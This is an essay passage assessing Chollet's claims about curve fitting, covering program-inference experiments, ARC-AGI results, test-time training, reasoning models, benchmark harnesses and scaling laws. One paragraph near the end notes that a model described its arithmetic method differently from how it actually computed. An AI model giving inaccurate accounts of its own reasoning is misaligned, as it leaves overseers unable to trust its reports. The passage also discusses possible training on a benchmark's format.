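In all these experiments, the researchers chose the procedure in advance and trained a network to carry it out. Program inference is more demanding because the network has to work out an unfamiliar procedure from examples. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested this with a network whose training data they knew completely. They generated about seven million formulas from a variable x, the four arithmetic operations and functions such as sine and square root, with at most six operations in each. A small Transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that matched all of them.

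The researchers measured the distance between formulas both by behaviour (the shapes of their graphs) and by structure (how their operations fit together). For each measure, they trained a network on formulas from the 80% nearest the centre and tested it on unseen formulas from the same region and from the remaining 20%.

| Test formulas | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
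| Familiar behaviour | 13.1% | 35.9% |
| New behaviour | 13.1% | 36.6% |
| Familiar structure | 18.8% | 41.6% |
| New structure | 13.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers chose their measure of distance in advance, as a fair test of the interpolation claim requires, and the results were mixed. New behaviour made no difference to the success rate, which is hard to explain if the network blends the outputs of similar formulas. New structure lowered the rate by nearly six percentage points, a relative drop of about 30%. When the researchers changed the mix of formulas between training and testing, the formulas the network solved were also closer to its training data than those it missed, as Chollet would expect.

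Larger networks did better, but each additional gain required multiplying the computation, and the penalty for new structure grew. Voigt and colleagues see this as a fundamental bottleneck in the architecture, but their evidence is too narrow to establish that. Their largest network had only eight layers, and it also failed on most formulas with familiar structure. They also did not let the networks write intermediate steps, which current coding models do. When allowed ten attempts, the network solved more formulas with new structure than it solved with familiar structure in one attempt. A user who has the 1,000 pairs can find the correct formula by checking each attempt against them.

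A scientific law is also a compact rule behind many observations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples for this, but the Transformer predicted the forces poorly. The formula that the researchers found to describe its predicted forces looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

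The result supports Chollet's view that a model can predict well without finding the program that produced its data. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because predicting positions does not require Newton's law. For a planet that moves in a circle round its sun at a steady speed, two earlier positions are enough:

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

Here θ is the angle that the planet covers between observations. At 60°, 2 cos θ is 1, so the next position is the current one minus the previous one. This rule predicts every such orbit exactly and contains no mass or force. Johannes Kepler similarly described the elliptical orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. Training rewarded the network only for predicting positions, so finding the law earned no extra reward if a shortcut predicted them equally well. A person asked only to continue the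 same tables might not find the law either.

### A network that learns its own programming language

If the form of the model is part of the problem, a different form trained in the same way should do better. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built for this purpose, the Neural Language Interpreter. One part takes examples of inputs and outputs and produces a short program in a vocabulary of learned instructions. Another part executes the program one instruction at a time. Gradient descent trains both parts together from examples alone, without anyone specifying what the instructions mean.

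The first program is only a guess. On a new task, the network's parameters stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the program until it reproduces the examples. This is possible because each position in the program can hold a blend of instructions, which is gradually pushed towards a single one.

The tests used sequences of 20 items. In one, the network learned to shift the items one to five places to the left and then had to shift them six to ten. In another, it practised shifts of seven to nine places and then had to make shifts of one to three. In the last, it had to combine operations it had learned separately. The table shows each method's accuracy on these new tasks. All the methods were almost perfect on tasks like those in training.

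| Method | Longer moves | Shorter moves | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer using examples in its prompt | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Earlier network that stores a program as one vector, with gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, first guess | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, with gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The network succeeded because of the vocabulary of instructions it learned. In the test with longer moves, it used one instruction for a move of one place and another for a move of two. For a move of eight places, which it had never seen, the search found a program with four single moves and two double ones. The search alone was not enough, since the earlier network also used it. Removing either the separate instructions or the step-by-step execution reduced average accuracy on new tasks from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

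The researchers designed these tests to expose the weaknesses of other methods, and the tasks are very simple. On DeepCoder, a harder benchmark of programs that process lists, the network did about as well as a leading method that learns from the programs themselves. The network handled longer programs better than the earlier vector network, but did worse when the order of operations changed or a new operation appeared. It also cannot choose between instructions depending on the data, which most useful programs need to do.

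Chollet deserves some credit for this result. One of the researchers works at Ndea, a laboratory he co-founded, and they thank him for early conversations about building recurrence into the design. Their method also relies on search at the time of use, which he has long recommended. But gradient descent found the instructions, the interpreter and the new programs. Macfarlane and colleagues turned complete failure on longer moves into almost complete success by changing what gradient descent had to fit.

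### What gradient descent contributes to the errors

The experiments on addition and on moving items all used gradient descent, both when they succeeded and when they failed. Digit labels and separate instructions changed the architecture, while longer sums changed the data. If gradient descent by itself prevented networks from learning procedures that work beyond their training examples, none of these changes should have helped. Architecture and data therefore explain the failures on longer inputs better than gradient descent does. In the orbit experiment, the most likely explanation is the training objective.

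Gradient descent puts little pressure on a model to replace a good approximation with an exact rule. With the usual loss for language models, the gradient on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. The gradient is therefore 50 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. If a set of heuristics works on nearly all the sums in the training data, there is almost no error left to correct. Sums are also a small part of ordinary text, so most of the gradient comes from other text.

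The small network in the grokking experiment stopped relying on memorised answers because weight decay kept changing its weights after its training errors had almost vanished, and because it saw the same few thousand pairs thousands of times. A language model usually sees most of its text only a few times. This may be why heuristics persisted in Pythia, although nobody has shown that longer training or stronger weight decay would have replaced them with an exact method.

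Chollet is right that training often stops at rules that fail on some inputs, and that fitting the data better does not guarantee an exact procedure. His explanation fits the errors that remain within the training range better than the failures on longer inputs. For addition, engineers have largely overcome those failures while still using gradient descent. But they already knew the procedure for addition, so they could choose labels, formats and practice examples to suit it. Nobody can make those choices in advance for a program that a general-purpose model has yet to find.

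## Reasoning models and learning at test time

A system given a new task has to find the procedure while working on the task. Chollet credits this test-time adaptation with nearly all the progress on ARC-AGI since 2024. Developers have made it work by searching through candidate programs, training the model further on the task's own examples, and having the model reason at length in writing.

### Writing and checking many programs

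In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks by writing code. GPT-4o got only about 5% of the hidden tasks right when it had to produce the output grid directly. Greenblatt instead asked it to reason about the rule and then write a Python function that turns each input grid into its output. He collected roughly 8,000 functions per task, ran them on the example inputs and compared the results with the example outputs. He gave the most promising failures back to the model, along with the wrong grids they produced, and asked for corrections. He then chose the answer for the test grid by majority vote among the functions that reproduced every example.

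In the sliding task described earlier, such a check would discard the mirror-image rule, however plausible it seemed to the model.

Checking turns a rare success into a likely one. If one function in 1,000 is right, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance that 8,000 independent attempts include at least one right function is

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

If only one function in a million is right, the chance falls to 0.8%, so the method depends on the model sometimes proposing roughly the right idea. A wrong function, such as one that slides only shapes of colours 2 and 3, can also fit the examples.

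Greenblatt solved about half of the public tasks he tried, and ARC Prize later measured a score of 43% on its semi-private tasks. GPT-4o's parameters stayed frozen throughout. The model could therefore write working programs for many tasks that it could not answer directly, but it needed an outside check to identify which ones worked.

### Training on the task's own examples

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) changed the model's parameters instead, a method known as test-time training. An ARC task with three examples provides very little data, so they made more. They hid each example's output in turn and asked the model to predict it from the other two examples, which gives three practice problems. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. If the rule slides shapes to the right, turning every grid a quarter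 turn clockwise changes it to one that slides them down, so the examples still share a single rule.

Gradient descent then trains the model briefly on these problems. The model answers the real test question, and the system discards the changes before starting the next task. To limit the computing resources this takes, the researchers left the original parameters alone and trained a small addition to them. A layer with a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million parameters. Multiplying a 4,096 × 16 table by a 16 × 4,096 table produces an addition of the same shape with only 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% as many.

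With this method, a model with eight billion parameters solved 53% of the public evaluation tasks. The largest gain in any model or setting tested was sixfold. Competitors in the 2024 ARC Prize contest confirmed the result on hidden tasks, where *ARC-AGI-3* reports that test-time training reached 53.5%. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won the 2025 contest, also used test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the team scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per task.

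These systems adapt by gradient descent, the procedure Chollet blames for deep learning's failure to adapt. Training on a few examples would fail with an untrained network, but it works when earlier training has given the network suitable skills.

### Long reasoning trained on checkable answers

To train a reasoning model, developers start with a language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem. The program gives 1 to each solution with the right answer and 0 to the others, and training makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards instead of from examples of correct output.

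In one common version, the size of the change depends on how far each attempt's reward is from the average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Once training ends, the parameters are frozen again, and the model adapts through what it writes. On the sliding task, it might propose a mirror image, compare that with the second example, find a mismatch and try sliding instead. Greenblatt used the same cycle of proposing and checking, but here the model also does the checking and can get it wrong.

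Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize accept that this produces some fluid intelligence, but think it has narrow limits. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and correct answers can be verified exactly. They say such models still depend on task-specific training, but on reasoning steps instead of task data. On this view, reinforcement learning supplies a dense sample of ways to reason, and the model interpolates between them.

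### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models before and after the training by a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

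The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models overtook them on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
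| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training concentrates on solutions the base model could already produce, and loses some of the rarer ones.

One reply is that allowing many attempts also rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the American AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also valid, and found that the trained models stayed ahead of the base models however many attempts they allowed. Guessing is not the whole explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid ones.

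Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) replied that the earlier training runs were too short and narrow. They trained a small model for much longer on more varied problems, and reported that it learned to solve some problems that the base model failed in every attempt.

The difference between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one is less sharp than either side's wording suggests. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts, so all 1,000 attempts in a test would almost certainly fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. Training can therefore bring a solution within practical reach even when the base model could already take every step.

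Either outcome poses some difficulty for Chollet's argument. If the training adds abilities, curve fitting followed by reinforcement learning can go beyond the original training text. If it only draws out existing abilities, base models could already reason much better than their direct answers showed. These experiments used fairly small open models, and outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading models of 2026 unless the developers release the versions that preceded reinforcement learning.

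### From o3 to ARC-AGI-2

In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks. ARC Prize reported that the model used six samples per task for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher. The larger run used 172 times as much computing, which works out to a gain of about five percentage points per tenfold increase. The costs per task given earlier are estimates, because o3 had no public price at the time.

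OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since *ARC Prize 2025* explains that those tasks exist to show test takers the Core Knowledge they will need. But it means o3 had already seen the format before the test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different, and scored 53% at its medium setting.

Scores fell when ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in the single digits. The next twenty months went as follows.

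| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | NVARC (contest winner) | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Not listed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Not listed |

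The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's analysis of that year's contest, and the 2026 figures come from its table of results. According to ARC Prize, contest entries can spend at most $50 on computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Commercial models have no such limit, so NVARC's 24% is a better result than it looks from its place in the table.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers got part of this rise by training on the test's format, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-like tasks, then train on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the space of tasks so densely that a model would need to adapt very little to solve another one. As evidence, the paper cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a task. ARC uses those colours for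 those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

This shows that Gemini 3 had learned the format well, but not necessarily by training on millions of generated tasks. The colour code has been public since 2019, so the model could have learned it from descriptions of the test. It is still reasonable to suspect such training, because small networks trained only on ARC data have shown how much it can achieve.

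### Small solvers

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has about seven million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the model Akyürek and colleagues used. It stores a draft answer and working notes as vectors and runs the same two-layer network on them repeatedly, updating the notes several times before each revision of the answer. This repetition gives it many sequential steps with few parameters. It solved about 45% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in ARC-AGI-2.

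Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a more recent network, an ordinary Transformer with 75 million parameters, took a little over four hours to train and test on one graphics processor. Its designers gave the network each cell's row and column, so it did not have to learn which cells lay above one another. Training it to predict four tokens ahead instead of one raised its ARC-AGI-1 score from about 70% to 76%. At test time it solves rotated and recoloured versions of each task and ranks the resulting answers, and it is allowed two guesses.

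The training data included the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, though not the answers to the test grids. This is fair because every test taker sees those pairs. It is a form of test-time training on all the tasks at once, and the network would presumably need more training to do as well on a task that arrived later. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network learned from the evaluation tasks' examples in the same way.

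The small network's 76% is almost exactly what o3 scored in its cheaper run, although o3 faced semi-private tasks and the small network faced public ones. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general ability when the solver was built for the test. On ARC-AGI-2 the small network scored only about 17%, or 22% with eight copies working together. Its success on ARC-AGI-1 also weakens the argument that the low scores of base models reveal an inherent limit of curve fitting. Scale did not help those models much, but a far smaller network solves most of the tasks when it is fitted by gradient descent to suitable data in a suitable form.

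AlexNot uses no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe it as a search for the program that best compresses the examples. A program scores well if it is short and leaves few errors to correct. "Slide every shape to the right" is shorter than a rule with an exception for colour 4, so it would score better if both fit the examples. The search is evolutionary, meaning it varies and recombines its better candidates. Hand-written detectors for things such as objects and movement help guide it.

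AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks (13.33%) at $0.000035 per task, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combined with NVARC's network, it reached 31.53% on the 2026 contest leaderboard, compared with the 24% that won in 2025, so the two kinds of system seem to solve partly different tasks. AlexNot's search produces readable programs and needs no training data. But people supplied the detectors, and under Chollet's definition of intelligence, such built-in knowledge counts against a system's efficiency just as experience does.

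### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make advance practice harder and to test more than finding a rule from given examples. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

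The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Only 25 of them are public, and *ARC-AGI-3* says the hidden ones are harder and deliberately different. To check that a new game was novel, the designers compared it with existing games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This is one of the few attempts to measure novelty before anyone takes the test, but it compares the games with one another, not with a model's training data.

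Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each person had one attempt and received the same information as the models.

The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

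(h / a)²

with h / a capped at 1.15. Here h comes from the middle of the ranking of people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%, at which point the test normally stops it. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

Low scores therefore look worse than they would under ordinary marking. Even so, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If each game had five levels, a model would get about that score by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games and finishing nothing else.

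ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, played the games. The models often identified what a single action did but failed to infer a general rule from it. They also mistook the games for others from training. Sometimes they finished a level without working out how the game worked, so they could not apply that success to the next one. Chollet's database picture predicts the confusion with other games, since the models seem to have retrieved the closest familiar one.

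### Two harnesses and two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees at each turn and what it can keep from earlier turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness had limited the performance of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for about 42 grids at most.

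OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. The human score is well below 100% because some people fail levels and the formula squares the penalty for every wasted move.

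Sol therefore failed to adapt partly because the harness kept it from remembering. Chollet largely accepted this point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports him as saying that testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they state the settings and the cost.

His distinction matters because a specialised harness can hide how little a model adapts. In one experiment in *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the model stayed at 0% on a further game. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and use the controls, so the 0% score suggests that the harness had supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

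When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
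| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a gain of 54.9 points in two months. The adapter lets the model keep its own conclusions, but it does not play the games or contain advice about them, so crediting the other 37 points to the harness alone would be misleading.

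The 62.7% run cost about $26,100, or $475 per game, and the 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $342 per game. More reasoning made the Standard runs cheaper because the model finished in fewer actions. At medium effort, Astra scored only 38.6% and cost about $48,100. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", though a model may still carry notes from one turn to the next at that setting.

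### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) adds that this figure covers the levels Astra completed in a run with the adapter at the highest effort, and that Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves on average. That run scored 98.6%, so the comparison excludes few levels.

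The finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning systems need a dense sample of a situation before they can handle it. Players gain experience of a game only by taking actions, and Astra learned these games from less experience than most of the people who finished them. If the median here comes from the published scoring method, it excludes people who failed a level, which makes the comparison harder for Astra.

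Counting actions leaves out other resources, though. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, and it was trained on far more text about games than any person has read. Under Chollet's definition, that knowledge would count against it. Developers could also have trained models on invented games of the same general kind, a risk that *ARC-AGI-3* anticipates. The hidden games limit how much such training could help, but they don't rule out that it happened.

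ARC Prize warns that the games are bounded and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can trust a rule after seeing it work once or twice, which is rarely true outside games. Mike Knoop, its co-founder, said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI [artificial general intelligence] yet". Chollet and his colleagues had set a narrower bar for beating ARC-AGI-3, which was to match human efficiency on games the system was seeing for the first time. With the adapter, Astra met that bar less than six months after the launch.

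### Later models and the open contest

Other companies soon reported similar scores. These appear in ARC Prize's results, which don't list the harness or the cost. The results also include a score of 99.95% for GPT-6, so they evidently include runs that used a provider's adapter. The high scores are therefore not comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
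| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek's model, in the lower half of the table, solve about four in five ARC-AGI-2 tasks, including some that take people five minutes, yet they score almost nothing on the games. ARC Prize suspects that the models practised on ARC-like grids, which would explain the gap. Weaker memory over hundreds of turns or a less favourable harness would also explain it. Whatever the cause, a model that can infer a rule from given examples cannot necessarily work out which examples to look for.

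ARC Prize (2026) split the $2 million in prizes for its 2026 open contest between ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2, and guaranteed that the best open-source solution to ARC-AGI-2 would win that test's grand prize. The first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 went to The Duck, a Tufa Labs agent that runs a 27-billion-parameter model locally. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the agent worse and that it did better when left to improvise. Case and Danger say the forthcoming fourth version of the test will concern open-ended innovation, but ARC Prize had published no official material on it when they wrote.

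### Rules the model wrote for itself

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

Suppose that in an invented game, a player presses a key and a block slides until it meets a wall. The player then finds that a door opens when the block stops on a yellow cell, and notes two rules: "K1: block → right until wall" and "block on yellow ⇒ door open". With these rules, the player can work out which keys will open the door in a new layout without further trials. Planning this way would help to explain why Astra needed so few actions. The models of the previous spring failed to plan this way when they noticed an effect but did not turn it into a rule.

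Gary Marcus, who had long argued that neural networks need symbols and variables, read this as support for his position. Gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", in which he wrote that the model looked impressive and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models.

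Marcus has a point about the usefulness of symbols. A rule about any block and any wall applies to layouts the player has never seen, which is what he said simple pattern matching would miss. This is weaker support for the hybrids he recommends, in which engineers add machinery for handling symbols, because ARC Prize describes a notation that the model developed while playing. If a network trained by gradient descent and reinforcement learning did this without a separate symbolic component, then symbols matter but engineers don't have to build them in. OpenAI would have to disclose more about Astra's design to settle whether it has such a component.

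It also remains to be shown that the written rules guide the model's moves. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when it had added by a different method, so a model's notes can differ from what it does. The gap between the two harnesses suggests that keeping the hidden reasoning matters a great deal, but that reasoning contains more than the rules, so the rules may not explain the gap. A direct test would be to change one rule in the notes, for instance by swapping two keys, and check whether the model's next moves follow the changed rule.

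## Whether the failures are inherent: the argument and the reply from scaling

Chollet's forecast that larger models will keep failing depends on what he means by "inherent". The word could mean that no fitted curve can avoid the failures, that some curves avoid them but training does not find such curves, or that training finds such curves only with far more data and computation than the task should need.

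The line y = wx cannot match x² for any value of w, so no amount of training would make it fit. By contrast, circuit theory shows that a Transformer can add exactly, but language models tend to learn heuristics that work most of the time. Thomm and colleagues' models did learn to combine skills they already had, but they needed about a million examples, so the problem in that case was the amount of training data required.

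In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet makes three claims that have different implications for scaling. The first is that most programs cannot take the form of a network, and scaling is useless for a task that no fitted curve can do. The second is that other programs may not be learnable. If training misses the right curve, a larger model might find it, or developers might have to change the data or the objective. The third is that deep learning models are "terribly inefficient". If cost is the only problem, scaling works for anyone who can pay.

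### The argument in four premises

Chollet does not number his premises, but his argument needs four.

| Premise | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Models fail with novelty, phrasing and programs | That there is something to explain |
| The failures persisted while models grew | That scale removes them slowly, if at all |
| Curve fitting explains the failures best | That no fitted curve avoids them, or that training misses the ones that do |
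| Scaling leaves curve fitting unchanged | That larger models share whatever limits curve fitting has |

The models Chollet describes did fail in these ways. There is little evidence about current models that answer without reasoning first. Reasoning models have overcome many of the failures on unfamiliar puzzles and long sums.

Chollet overstates how persistent the failures are when he says that scaling brought no progress at all. Sensitivity to new names and numbers, for example, almost vanished in GPT-4o. His ARC-AGI-1 figures do show very slow improvement, with a 50,000-fold increase in scale cutting the share of unsolved tasks from 100% to about 90%. If every further 50,000-fold increase removed a tenth of the remaining failures, reaching 50% would take a total increase of about 10³¹-fold. Nobody could build a model that large, so in practice such slow progress can be no better than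 none. But the calculation assumes a steady rate, and abilities sometimes improve abruptly, as in the grokking experiments, so the trend cannot show that scaling could never overcome these failures.

The argument's weakest premise is its explanation of why the failures persisted. Chollet argues that they persisted because the models are still parametric curves fitted by gradient descent and still use the Transformer architecture. Most of the models also kept the same training objective, predicting the next token. Seven years of observing such models cannot show which of these constants caused the failures. To find out, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. They did this in the experiments on addition and on moving items in a list, and the results pointed to architecture and data, not gradient descent.

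In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) looks for the cause in the task instead. He distinguishes whether a class of models contains a function from whether a learner can find that function from data. A good cipher is easy to compute for someone with the key, but no practical learner can work it out from examples of encrypted text. That failure is inherent in learning from examples, so a search through programs would fail too.

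Zhao ranks tasks by the feedback they give, from none to immediate and certain verification. He thinks code generation has progressed steadily because code gives dense feedback. An undeclared variable, for example, causes an error at a particular line. He doubts that scaling alone will solve the tasks with poor feedback, so he shares some of Chollet's pessimism without blaming curve fitting. His ranking is a proposal and he has not tested its forecasts, but it explains why the same kind of curve fitting improved much faster at some tasks than at others, which Chollet's explanation does not.

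The remaining premise, that scaling leaves curve fitting unchanged, is true by definition, but it supports the argument only if the failures do not depend on size. Suppose a network approximates x² between −1 and 1 with a chain of equal straight segments whose ends lie on the curve.

| Segments | Largest error between −1 and 1 | Output at x = 3 (correct answer: 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
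| 100 | 0.0001 | 4.96 |

Adding segments to the fitted curve removes nearly all of one error but very little of the other. So we can't predict which of a larger model's failures will remain just from knowing that it is still a fitted curve.

### The case for scaling

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known defence of scale in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to exploit growing computing power, particularly search and learning, eventually beat methods that have researchers' own knowledge built into them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

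Chollet draws a different lesson from chess. He says that researchers learned little about intelligence when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because the program could play only chess and similar games. Both readings can be right, because search is a general method and Deep Blue was a narrow program that used it.

Chollet's preferred remedy, a search through programs, also exploits computing power, so it fits Sutton's essay as well as larger language models do. The essay does not claim that making language models larger is enough. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he doubted language models were the way forward, because they learn from human text and not from their own experience.

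In "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), written after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made a claim closer to the one Chollet attacks. He argued that a large enough network, trained on varied enough data, will learn to generalise and reason because this becomes the easiest way to reduce its remaining errors. A model first learns spelling, grammar and common facts. After that, many of its errors come at points such as the last line of a proof, where predicting the next word means following the argument.

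This answers the charge that prediction rewards only memory, but it doesn't show how strongly prediction rewards reasoning. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires reasoning, and learning to reason raises the probability a model gives to the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the average loss falls by only about 0.0022. Such a small reward may be enough for a model to learn to reason once it has learned everything easier. It also means that a large change in ability can be hard to see in the average loss.

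OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, made a current version of the case in November 2026. He describes AI development as building a large computer, using it to train a model to predict a large body of data, and then drawing out the abilities the model has acquired. In his view, abilities from fluent conversation to research mathematics are "emergent latent capabilities from progress on this one metric", which is how well the model predicts the next token.

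### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the losses added by a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

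Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Halving the model-size term requires doubling N^0.34, so N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7. That would bring Chinchilla to about 540 billion parameters and lower its loss from 1.94 to 1.89. Halving the term again would require another 7.7-fold increase, making the model 59 times its original size. Halving the data term requires about 12 times as many tokens.

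The law therefore gives some support to both sides. Loss falls predictably as models grow, and the formula sets no floor above E. But each equal improvement takes more resources than the last, as one would expect if the failures were a matter of the resources needed to avoid them.

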